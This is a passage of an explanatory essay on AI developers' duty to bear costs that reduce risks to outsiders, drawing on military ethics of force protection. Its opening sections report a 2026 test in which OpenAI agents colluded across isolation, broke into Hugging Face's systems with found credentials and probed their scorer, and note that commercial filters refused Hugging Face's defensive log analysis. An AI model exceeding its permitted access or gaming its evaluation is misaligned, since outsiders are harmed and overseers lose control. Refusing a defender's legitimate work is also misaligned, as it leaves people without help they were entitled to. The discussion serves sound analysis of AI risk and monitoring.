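# Whether AI developers must bear costs to reduce the risks they impose on outsiders

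## What does it mean for an AI developer to pass risk to other people?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, gives them away or uses them itself. Its systems can harm people who have no dealings with the company, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal attacks with a model's help. The developer can often lower such risks by making a sacrifice, such as dropping a feature that customers would pay for or delaying a launch by a few weeks. Whether it has a moral duty to do so is a question in the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy about when one party may expose another to possible harm. Military ethics has an older version of the problem, since an army can protect its own soldiers by using methods that put more civilians in danger.

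### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, but nobody there had directed the agents to attack anyone. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, adds that such tests help the company decide which safeguards a model needs when it goes into use.

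The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI at first described the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI found no resulting improvement in the agents' scores.

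METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The inquiry did not cover checking OpenAI's own report, so the facts below about which safeguards OpenAI had but did not use come from OpenAI alone.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose models had attacked it. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace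 their access tokens, which left them with a little of the clean-up. OpenAI listed four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered with credentials they found in public.

This loss was modest compared with the harms that people fear from AI. It makes a good starting case because it is well documented and is not the only such incident. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

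### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a risk: deciding about it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) developed this scheme into a step-by-step method. One person can hold several roles, so the analyst asks who holds which and looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. A mountaineer holds all three, and few people would say that she wrongs anybody by climbing. A wrong is more plausible when one party decides and benefits while another is only exposed.

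OpenAI alone decided to run the July test, and it chose the models and which safeguards to leave off. It also stood to gain the most, because it would learn what its models could do. Its customers and the wider public might have gained too, if the results led to better safeguards. OpenAI bore some of the risk itself, since the agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Hugging Face may have shared in the public benefit, but it had no say in the test and never agreed to accept an intrusion in exchange. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and it predicts that the incident will raise questions of liability. The absence of malice affects how harshly to judge OpenAI, but OpenAI still made the decision without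 Hugging Face.

Hugging Face did not agree to be attacked, even if it was arguably partly responsible for the breach. The agents got in through flaws in its platform and through credentials that users had left in public view. Any company with servers on the internet expects attacks, but that doesn't mean it consents to them, just as a householder with a weak lock has not given burglars permission to enter.

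In this case Hugging Face was an *outsider*, or third party, meaning a person or organisation exposed to a risk from an AI system who neither makes the system nor chose to use it. Someone who opens ChatGPT, by contrast, is a user. She has at least picked the product and can stop using it, even if she knows little about its risks or uses it because her employer does. The same organisation can be a user of one system and an outsider to another. Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's unreleased research model, but a user of the commercial AI models with which it tried to analyse the attack.

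### What a developer can give up

A developer *absorbs a cost* when it gives up capability, revenue or speed so that outsiders face less risk.

A developer gives up capability when it removes a function or trains a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, did something similar in June 2026, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an Anthropic manager described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Refusals can also burden the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face first tried to study the attack logs with commercial models, they blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download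 and run. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, but the episode is a reason to count the harm that removing a function causes outsiders as well as the harm it prevents.

A developer gives up revenue when it restricts who can use its product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra, a model whose hacking abilities worried the company, only to a small group at first, including the US government and companies in a vetted cybersecurity programme. OpenAI would widen access, and could then sell Astra to more customers, only once it was confident that the model helped defenders with less potential for misuse.

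A developer gives up speed when it waits for tests or better protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

In practice, these costs are hard to separate. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run, and a company could otherwise use that power for research or for customers. It is also hard to tell why a company made a given sacrifice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The other reason for them was Astra's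 abilities. OpenAI spoke of "great cost" but did not publish a total. Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### Creating a risk, transferring it, failing to prevent it

According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the standard definition of "risk" among risk analysts is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. A developer can be connected to such a risk in several ways, and the moral judgement depends on which.

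A developer *creates* a risk when its own activity produces the danger. For example, there was no chance that these agents would attack Hugging Face until OpenAI started the test.

A developer *transfers* a risk when it lowers its own risk or cost in a way that raises the risk to someone else. The July test probably contains an example. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that calculation with hindsight, and the monitors it had in early July might have done worse. Still, the lack of monitoring is harder to defend than the lack of filters. Filters that stop a model from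 attacking would have defeated a test of how well it attacks, whereas a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't affect the measurement until someone steps in. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It saved money this way, and outsiders carried part of the resulting risk. OpenAI carried part of it too, as the breach of its own cluster showed, but a developer can transfer risk without intending harm or escaping all danger itself.

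*Failing to prevent* a risk is different from imposing one. For example, a provider other than OpenAI whose model refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs withheld help against a danger it had not created. Most people think we have a stronger duty to avoid harming strangers than to rescue them.

Misuse falls between these cases. In its account of the safeguards for Astra, OpenAI distinguishes the risk that malicious people use the model from the risk that the model takes harmful actions of its own, and notes that the latter arises during internal development as well as after release. If the model causes harm without a malicious user, the harm does not depend on anyone outside the developer doing wrong. A criminal who uses the model bears much of the blame for the result, but the developer made the model and made it available to him, so it is more than a bystander who failed to step in.

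### Why the cost does not show up in the developer's accounts

Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that saves money on smoke filters may give its neighbours coughs and dirty washing, but the price of its goods does not include these costs. Hugging Face's staff likewise spent hours rebuilding machines because of OpenAI's test, and nobody planning the test had to budget for that time.

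Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare and that makes no policy recommendations. In discussing market failures, they argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are difficult to trace. Many of the harms fall on third parties. For example, when people use a system to make sexual images of someone without her consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. The law may not correct these incentives, because it is often unclear which design choice led to a harm, and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share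 the responsibility.

The passage describes incentives but does not measure how much they reduce safety work. The Hugging Face incident fits it imperfectly, since the harm was concentrated on a few victims and came to light within days. But the incident does support the argument about tracing. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events of the attack and still could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July through its own investigation. An outsider who depends on the developer to learn who caused the harm is poorly placed to get compensation from that developer.

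### Whom experts hold responsible

Many specialists think that developers should carry much of the burden. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this question, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before the break-in, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

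Participants rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor is for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, taken as one group. "Affected stakeholders", which covers members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, mostly received 2 or 3. On a matching scale of vulnerability, the public received 4 or 5 and developers 3 or 4. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

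For most risks, the rating of developers met a strict test of consensus, with at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. But the panel was less representative than one might expect from its size. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, only nine reported working for a leading AI company, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

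Even a perfect sample of experts would not settle whether developers must bear the cost of reducing risk. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they asked for a single rating. A participant could therefore give developers a 5 because they are best able to act, without believing that they must act at their own expense. Participants were not asked what precautions would cost or how much of that cost a developer ought to accept. The researchers describe the disagreement over responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that it depends on how people weigh direct against remote causes and where they think liability should sit, and more data would not remove it. Agreement among experts is evidence of what thoughtful people believe, but whether they are right depends on their reasons.

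Suppose a developer could lower the risk its AI system poses to outsiders by giving up some capability, revenue or speed. Does it have a moral duty to do so, even where no law requires it and no customer would reward it? If so, what is the basis of that duty, how much must the developer give up, and what, if anything, would excuse it?

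## How much risk must soldiers accept to spare civilians?

In the military version of the problem, soldiers who come under fire from a house often have a choice. They can call in artillery or an air strike from a safe distance, which may kill everyone in the building, or they can go in on foot, which lets them see whom they are shooting at but may get some of them killed. *Force protection* means the measures an army takes to keep its own soldiers from harm. The dispute is about how much risk an army may impose on *noncombatants*, civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, to protect its soldiers.

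### Double effect and Walzer's revision

Most of this debate starts from the doctrine of *double effect*, a principle from Catholic moral theology about harm that a person foresees but does not intend. In war, it allows soldiers to attack a military target even when they know civilians will die, as long as they do not aim at the civilians and the expected harm is not out of proportion to the target's military value.

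An example from Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, suggests that a proportionality requirement may rule out little. The Allies want to bomb a German tank factory in a working-class district in 1943. They do not want to kill nearby residents, but they know that many may die because bombing is inaccurate. Stopping tank production matters so much to the war that planners could describe almost any number of deaths as "not disproportionate".

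In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must do more than avoid intending harm to civilians. They must also intend *not* to harm them, and act on that intention by taking steps to reduce the harm, even at some personal sacrifice. This requirement is usually called *double intention*. Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) explains that if the absence of a bad intention were enough, a soldier could escape blame by concentrating on the military target, telling himself that harm to civilians was a side effect, and then doing exactly what he had been about to do.

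Walzer's main example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in France in the First World War. Richards's job was to open cellar doors and throw in grenades in case German soldiers were hiding below. He worried that he might kill French civilians and so commit what he called "innocent murder", so he decided to shout a warning first. Any Germans in the cellar could then have come out shooting. Walzer called this "fighting well" and considered it what we expect of soldiers, not something beyond the call of duty.

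Walzer limits this demand. Soldiers already run risks for their mission, so he holds that the extra risks must not endanger it, because then the original ones would be pointless. He also separates the duty to avoid killing people from any duty to rescue them. Israel sent commandos to Entebbe airport in 1976 to free hostages, and he thinks it would have had no obligation to go if the hostages had been Swedes. But soldiers whose own attack endangers Swedes must try not to kill them.

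### Kasher and Yadlin's ranking of duties

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher who had helped the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) draw up its ethical codes, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a code of ethics for armies that fight terrorists. According to *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013), the code requires a state to protect first the lives of its own civilians and of any foreign civilians under its effective control, then its soldiers, and last foreign civilians outside its control. This position, which can be called the *priority of combatants*, allows soldiers to protect themselves even when doing so puts civilians on the other side at equal or greater risk.

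Part of the case for the ranking concerns what a state owes its soldiers. Kasher and Yadlin describe a soldier as a "citizen in uniform", and in Israel he is often a conscript. The state has a duty to protect its citizens' lives, and it still has a limited form of this duty to those it drafts, so it needs a strong reason to send them into danger. A soldier may therefore ask what justifies the risk he runs. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* that defending his fellow citizens justifies it, but that protecting a terrorist's neighbours in a place the soldier's state does not control is no reason for additional risk.

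Kasher and Yadlin complain that most writers look at how an army treats the enemy but ignore how the state treats its own troops. Two countries might obey the laws of war equally well, even though one owes its soldiers an explanation whenever it puts them in danger and the other treats them as expendable. Someone who examined only their conduct towards the enemy would find no moral difference between the two countries, which Kasher and Yadlin consider absurd.

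The other part of Kasher and Yadlin's case is that a state's responsibility for civilians depends on whether it has *effective control* of the territory where they live. A state has effective control when it has established authority there and can use it. It is then responsible for the security of everyone who lives there, citizen or not. Where the state lacks control, they argue, it is not responsible for the conditions in which terrorists operate among ordinary residents. The terrorists chose to fight from there, so the blame for the danger falls first on them.

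Kasher and Yadlin still require an army to keep harm to foreign civilians proportionate, and to reduce it further where it can do so without added danger to its troops or its mission. They point to the more than 150,000 telephone warnings that Israel gave during Operation Cast Lead, its campaign in Gaza in 2008 and 2009, and to cases in which commanders postponed killing a wanted man. They also discuss a terrorist who takes refuge in a building with civilians inside. Bombing it would kill everyone inside, and sending in infantry would put the soldiers at high risk. Kasher and Yadlin would send a heavy armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls, so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. The crew would face little danger beyond that of being in a war zone. An army that keeps looking for such methods could save many lives, and Walzer would have no reason to object. He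 disagrees with Kasher and Yadlin about what soldiers should do when no such method is available.

### The captured kibbutz

Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Walzer attacked the ranking in a magazine article in May 2009. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had captured Manara, a kibbutz on Israel's northern border, and that the IDF was about to retake it. Sloane (2014) sets out the four versions of the case in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*. In the first, the militia mingles with the Israeli residents and uses them as shields. In the second, the shields are well-meaning volunteers from abroad, and in the third they are foreigners who came to protest against Israel's policies. In the fourth, the residents have escaped in time, and Hezbollah has brought in villagers from southern Lebanon to serve as shields.

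Margalit and Walzer concluded that the IDF must take the same care in all four cases. Israel may not accept more harm to foreign captives than it would accept to its own citizens. They argue by changing one feature of the captives at a time, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which change weakens the duty. If soldiers should run some risk to avoid killing captive Israelis, it seems wrong to run less because the captives are foreign. It can hardly matter whether those foreigners admire Israel or dislike it. And if the captives are foreigners who dislike Israel, it is difficult to see why they should get less protection because they are Lebanese.

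Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that the duty to spare civilians does not weaken in any of the four versions of the Manara case. Because Manara lies inside Israel, they counted all four as cases of effective control, in which Israel would have to act like a police force and could not accept any civilian deaths as collateral damage. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to attack, and that Israel's legal jurisdiction over Manara has no moral relevance. Margalit and Walzer seem to be right about the kibbutz. In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin added that control depends on the ability to impose one's will, if necessary through battle, even if one has not yet done so. But if the prospect of winning a battle is enough, a strong army has that ability in a great many places, and Gaza is excluded mainly because effective control also requires established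 authority. It is not obvious why a bystander's claim not to be killed should depend on whether the army has established authority there.

In the same exchange, the two sides disagreed about what counts as a cost. Kasher and Yadlin said they accepted Walzer's 1977 demand that soldiers bear costs to reduce harm, and that leaflets, phone calls and non-lethal warning shots met it. "In our understanding of double effect 'cost' does not require jeopardy," they wrote. Margalit and Walzer thought warnings were not enough, and cited the American "free fire zones" in Vietnam. Some civilians stayed in these zones after repeated warnings because they were old or sick, were looking after someone who was, feared looters or had nowhere to go. To spare such people, an army must find out whether they are still there, and the soldiers who go to look will probably be in danger.

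Another reader, the Israeli political scientist Avineri, called it "preposterous" to expect an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of the people it is fighting to defend. He wrote that no elected leader would promise to endanger his soldiers equally for both. Margalit and Walzer replied that their claim was narrow. They said a state need not give foreigners health care, police protection or defense from third parties, and owes them equal care only against the risks that its own attack imposes. In the October exchange with Margalit and Walzer, the economist Menahem Yaari compared this to the commandment against killing, which protects every victim equally, regardless of nationality.

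In the September exchange about conscription, the historian Shmuel Galai wrote that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers, whereas the IDF consists largely of "civilians bearing arms". Margalit and Walzer replied briefly that this explains why Israelis are so sensitive to military deaths, but is no reason to treat conscripts as anything other than combatants. Galai had a point, because a state can't tell a conscript that he chose the danger. But the civilians at risk did not choose it either, so the conscript's lack of consent is not by itself a reason to favour him.

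### Is "some risk" too much to ask?

Several writers think Walzer's view demands more of soldiers than morality or law does. A 2010 essay in The New Atlantis accepts that armies may knowingly cause "a good many incidental deaths" to prevent something worse. Sloane, an international lawyer, has more specific objections to the guideline Margalit and Walzer drew from the kibbutz.

One problem is that the guideline varies with the attacker. North Korea's government would probably expose its own population to very high risks in a war. If an army only had to treat enemy civilians as it treats its own, North Korea could be reckless with everybody and still comply. Sloane admits that the example is extreme, but it shows that equal treatment is not enough. Armies must also meet a minimum standard of care, even toward their own people.

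Sloane also thinks the guideline leaves no room for loyalty. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that a father may save his daughter instead of several strangers, and that citizens may show each other a weaker form of the same partiality. The usual reply is that the father may not *kill* strangers to save her. Hurka agrees that soldiers may show less partiality when killing is involved, but he thinks they may still show some.

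Finally, Sloane observes that no army has ever treated both groups of civilians equally. Even the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had lawyers examine almost every strike, did not try to meet this standard. This is a good reason to doubt that the guideline describes existing law. It is weaker evidence about whether armies ought to follow the guideline, and Sloane himself allows that it may have value as an ethical ideal.

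Kasher and Yadlin returned to the dispute in 2016, in the journal *Philosophia*. Walzer had argued there that soldiers must accept "some risk" to reduce civilian deaths, and they objected that this phrase was too vague for commanding an army. If each soldier or brigade commander decided how much risk was enough, units could not coordinate, and soldiers' survival would depend on their officers' personal values. Kasher and Yadlin distinguished between justified risk, which the mission requires, and excessive risk. They thought the risk Walzer wanted soldiers to take was often excessive. They admired soldiers who volunteered for it, but argued that we cannot use the conduct of people who exceed their duty to work out what duty requires.

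They also disputed the assumption that soldiers are always safer than the people around them. The enemy aims at soldiers, who usually do not aim at civilians. Soldiers face mines, roadside bombs and tunnels dug for kidnapping, while civilians can often leave or take shelter. They resisted the comparison with American forces in Afghanistan, who were supposed to be fighting partly for the benefit of the Afghans they endangered. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher of war, has made that consideration central to his own account.

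In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, Walzer (2016) said that their position allowed no risk to soldiers beyond what the mission required. He doubted that they could hold it consistently, because they also accept the rule of proportionality. Sometimes the safest way to attack will kill too many civilians to be proportionate, and the soldiers will have to take extra risk for the civilians' sake by using a more dangerous method. Kasher and Yadlin could reply that the army may call off the attack, or that the more dangerous method has become part of what the mission requires. Calling off the attack would avoid the difficulty. But if the mission is necessary and the soldiers go ahead, the state has put them in greater danger for the sake of foreign civilians, and it must already be able to justify this to them.

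Walzer admitted that he could not say how much risk was enough, and thought it would be presumptuous for a philosopher in an office to try. When presented with a list of the dangers soldiers face, he replied that civilians had faced far greater dangers in the wars from Korea to Gaza. This is relevant to how much sympathy civilians deserve, but judging the value of any particular precaution requires knowing how much danger it would add for soldiers and remove for civilians.

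### Luban and the baseline problem

David Luban, a law professor at Georgetown University, defends a version of Walzer's conclusion with different arguments. He imagines an army invading a city where enemy fighters are scattered among civilians. In what he calls Close Engagement, soldiers go from house to house and hold their fire when civilians are present, except in clear self-defence. In Distant Engagement, they use artillery, aircraft or drones, which are safer for the soldiers but distinguish less well between fighters and civilians. Pilots can face a similar choice, as when NATO pilots flew high over Kosovo in 1999 to avoid anti-aircraft fire.

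Luban points out that we can settle this choice in advance by how we describe it. Soldiers sound like cowards if we say that they offload risk onto civilians by fighting from a distance, and like heroes if we say that they brave extra risk to spare civilians by fighting at close quarters. These are the only two ways of fighting, so under these descriptions soldiers either fall short of their duty or exceed it. Which description is fair depends on the *baseline of care*, the minimum precaution that soldiers owe.

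In 2020, Walzer imagined an army with an acceptable plan of attack. One junior officer suggests a change that would make the soldiers safer and the civilians less safe, and another suggests a change that would greatly reduce the risk to civilians and slightly increase it for the soldiers. Walzer would probably reject the first proposal and adopt the second, though he was surer about the rejection, because shifting a risk onto others seems worse to him than declining to take one on. The comparison requires an existing plan. Walzer conceded that soldiers in a real battle usually have no such starting point and can't tell whether they are shifting risk onto civilians or declining to take on more themselves.

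Luban argues that an army owes enemy civilians the same minimum of care that it owes its own civilians when they are caught in the fighting. Soldiers may do more than this minimum for some people without having to do it for everyone. If Richards had thought that his own children were in the cellar, he could have taken extraordinary risks for them without owing as much to every child in France. This weakens Avineri's complaint considerably, because soldiers can still show loyalty to their own people by doing more for them than the minimum. It also deals with the case of North Korea, because the standard is the care that an army ought to take of its own people, not the care it actually takes.

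One of Luban's reasons for this minimum is that every life has equal worth. It is often acceptable to pass some risk to others, for example by buying a large car that is safer for its driver but more dangerous to other drivers. But Luban thinks it is wrong to put a large risk on others to escape a small one, because doing so treats one's own life as worth more than theirs. He accepts that a soldier's life counts in full when an army weighs the harm of an attack, but he denies that it counts for more because the soldier is useful to the army.

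Another reason is professional honour. Facing danger is part of the purpose of some occupations, such as firefighting. When newspapers reported that Israeli units in Gaza had been "going in heavy", Luban asked military ethicists at West Point, the American military academy, for their views. All who answered believed that soldiers must accept some added risk. One, an army major who had fought in Iraq, was unsure whether a soldier must value his life less than a civilian's, but wrote, "I insist that he must not treat his own life as more valuable." A colonel was more hesitant about cases in which civilians help the enemy. Luban quotes only four replies, all from career officers with philosophical training, and says they are not representative. Kasher and Yadlin fairly object that soldiers may be mistaken about what their duty includes. The appeal to honour is also harder to apply to conscripts,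 who did not choose the profession.

The third reason does not depend on the profession, and it is probably the strongest. Soldiers can protect their fellow citizens by defending them from the enemy or by not killing them through their own actions. An army owes the first kind of protection mainly to its own people, but everyone has a duty not to kill any innocent person. Luban compares the idea that soldiers may be less careful with foreigners to the idea that one may drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are not one's countrymen. He also compares soldiers to someone who handles explosives or dangerous chemicals. If something goes wrong, even through no fault of hers, she may have to choose between taking a risk to contain it and running away, which leaves the danger to passers-by. Running away seems clearly immoral, because she created the situation in which someone has to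 be at risk.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher of war, objects that if the duty not to harm always outweighed the duty to protect, armies could not fight at all, not even to stop a massacre. So a special duty to protect fellow citizens may sometimes outweigh the duty not to harm strangers. Luban replies that the soldiers he describes can fight at close quarters instead of either bombing from a distance or abandoning their citizens. This reply works when fighting at close quarters would protect the citizens about as well as bombing would. Lazar's objection remains when close fighting would be too slow or too likely to fail.

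### The risk transfer ratio

Luban proposes a way to compare the two tactics. His *risk transfer ratio* is the extra risk that a tactic puts on civilians, divided by the risk that soldiers spare themselves by choosing it:

*risk transfer ratio = (civilians' risk from distant fighting − civilians' risk from close fighting) ÷ (soldiers' risk from close fighting − soldiers' risk from distant fighting)*

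A ratio above one means soldiers are passing on more risk than they avoid. Luban does not expect commanders to calculate it exactly, though an army that has searched many houses may know how many soldiers it lost per hundred searches. The ratio is mainly a way to ask how much danger one group takes on for each unit of danger another avoids.

He applies it to Frank Richards with invented numbers. Suppose any civilians in the cellar will survive if Richards shouts and will certainly be killed or injured if he doesn't. If German soldiers are in the cellar, shouting gives him a 50% chance of death or injury, and throwing the grenade without a warning gives him none. Keeping quiet therefore raises the civilians' risk by 100 percentage points and lowers Richards's by 50, a ratio of 2 to 1.

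But this assumes that Richards meets Germans whenever he shouts. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds German soldiers and the rest hold civilians, his risk from shouting is a tenth of 50%, or 5%. Luban keeps the civilians' risk at 100% and gets a ratio of 20 to 1. That is the risk to a civilian who is actually in the cellar, but Richards does not know who is there, so it is more consistent to weight both risks by the odds. If he stays silent, there is a 90% chance that he harms civilians, and the ratio is 18 to 1. The correction is small here, but it matters when most of the cellars hold soldiers.

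| Assumption about occupied cellars | Risk to Richards if he shouts | Risk to civilians if he does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of meeting soldiers ignored | 50% | 100% | 2 to 1 |
| One in ten holds soldiers, Luban's figures | 5% | 100% | 20 to 1 |
| One in ten holds soldiers, both risks weighted | 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 |
| Nine in ten hold soldiers, both risks weighted | 45% | 10% | 2 to 9 |

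When both risks are weighted, the ratio stays above one as long as fewer than two thirds of occupied cellars hold soldiers. Richards would need a fair idea of who hides in cellars before he could say that giving a warning would expose him to too much risk. Luban adds that people tend to exaggerate small risks, because they picture what would happen if the enemy were there and forget how unlikely that is.

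The simplest rule to draw from the equal worth of soldiers' and civilians' lives is that soldiers may not choose a tactic that adds more risk to civilians than it removes from soldiers, but may choose one that adds less. Luban thinks honour requires more, and that soldiers should sometimes accept a larger risk to save civilians from a smaller one when the danger comes from the soldiers' own violence.

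The ratio is not enough on its own, because it doesn't measure the size of the risks. A ratio of 2 to 1 could mean that a soldier accepts a 50% chance of injury to save someone from certain injury, or a 0.5% chance to save someone from a 1% chance. Luban believes a 50% chance is too much to demand of any soldier, and that Richards would have been a hero if he had really faced it. A 5% chance may be within his duty. Walzer agreed when Luban asked him, and said he had assumed the real Richards ran very little risk.

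Even a 5% risk is high if a soldier has to face it repeatedly. A soldier who ran that risk at every cellar would more likely than not be dead or injured by the fourteenth. So a limit on the risk that duty can require should apply to a whole mission or tour of service as well as to each cellar. And if giving a warning is too dangerous for the soldier, it doesn't follow that he may throw the grenade without one. Luban points out that an army can also wait, go around a building or withdraw.

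Luban concludes that in the invaded city, the baseline will almost always require soldiers to accept more risk than they would by fighting from a distance. In desperate circumstances, such as when a unit is surrounded, it may require less risk than fighting house to house. An army would not flatten buildings full of its own citizens to keep its soldiers safe. He also thinks the ratio for distant fighting is almost certainly above one, and probably far above it, because trained soldiers have armour, weapons, medical care and comrades to help them. This is plausible, but he offers no casualty figures. The dangers that Kasher and Yadlin list do not refute it, because soldiers face many of them whichever tactic they choose.

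One of Kasher and Yadlin's examples shows how the result could go the other way. Terrorists in a building in Gaza are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot. Kasher and Yadlin suppose that the missile could kill some 20 people, that a company of infantry would probably arrive too late to stop it, and that 10 soldiers could die in the fight. They weigh this against the lives of "a few" neighbours. If those numbers are right, sending the infantry could lead to more soldiers dying than neighbours being saved, and it would probably fail to protect the town. Luban's simple rule would not require sending them. The numbers are invented, like those for Richards, but the example shows that someone can believe soldiers and civilians have equal worth and still sometimes agree with Kasher and Yadlin about what to do.

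### "Feasible" precautions in the law of war

The main legal text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods to minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, "unless circumstances do not permit". None of these rules depends on the civilians' nationality, so on this point the law matches Margalit and Walzer's view.

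The treaty does not specify how dangerous a precaution can be before it stops being feasible. "Feasible" can hardly cover everything that is technically possible, because armies would then have to take precautions that got their soldiers killed or made the mission fail. But if it excluded every precaution that added slightly to the danger, almost nothing would be left of the duty. During the negotiations, some governments said that feasible meant whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. The commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross objected that this was too broad, because an army could use the success of its operations as an excuse to neglect civilians. Luban, who reviewed the law as it stood in 2011, supposes that the drafters left the word vague because the parties never agreed.

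The law also lets an army weigh force protection against civilian harm, because keeping soldiers alive counts as a military advantage. Luban argues that a government may not also count the political benefit of avoiding casualties its public dislikes, since that advantage isn't military. Otherwise the countries least willing to accept casualties would be entitled to kill the most civilians. He infers that an army may not choose a tactic that it expects to kill more civilians than it saves soldiers. This would legally cap the risk transfer ratio at one. The interpretation is reasonable, but the treaty forbids "excessive" harm, and people can disagree about whether harm that exceeds the advantage is excessive.

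Criminal law is more lenient than the Protocol. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Luban warns against treating this as the standard of right conduct, because criminal statutes give defendants an extra margin of safety. An army can breach its duties under the Protocol without any of its officers being guilty of a crime.

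Bohrer and Osiel conclude that international law offers "no clear answers" about how far a state may go to protect its soldiers. They think much of the disagreement comes from treating different decisions as the same. A government has to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' when deciding whether to start a campaign. So does a commander choosing between bombing a town and clearing it house by house, and a company trying to free a captured comrade from a house where an elderly couple is trapped. Bohrer and Osiel argue that Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban each describe the law accurately for only one of these levels of decision.

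## What is risk-transfer war, and how well is it documented?

*Risk-transfer war* is the sociologist Martin Shaw's name for a way of fighting in which governments arrange in advance for their own soldiers to face little danger and for other people to face more. Shaw set out the theory in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) and then in a book, *The New Western Way of War* (2005). For example, a NATO pilot over Yugoslavia in 1999 had less to decide than Frank Richards, who chose for himself whether to shout into the cellar, because the pilot's commanders had already set a minimum height for his aircraft and his government had sent no ground troops.

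### Shaw's theory

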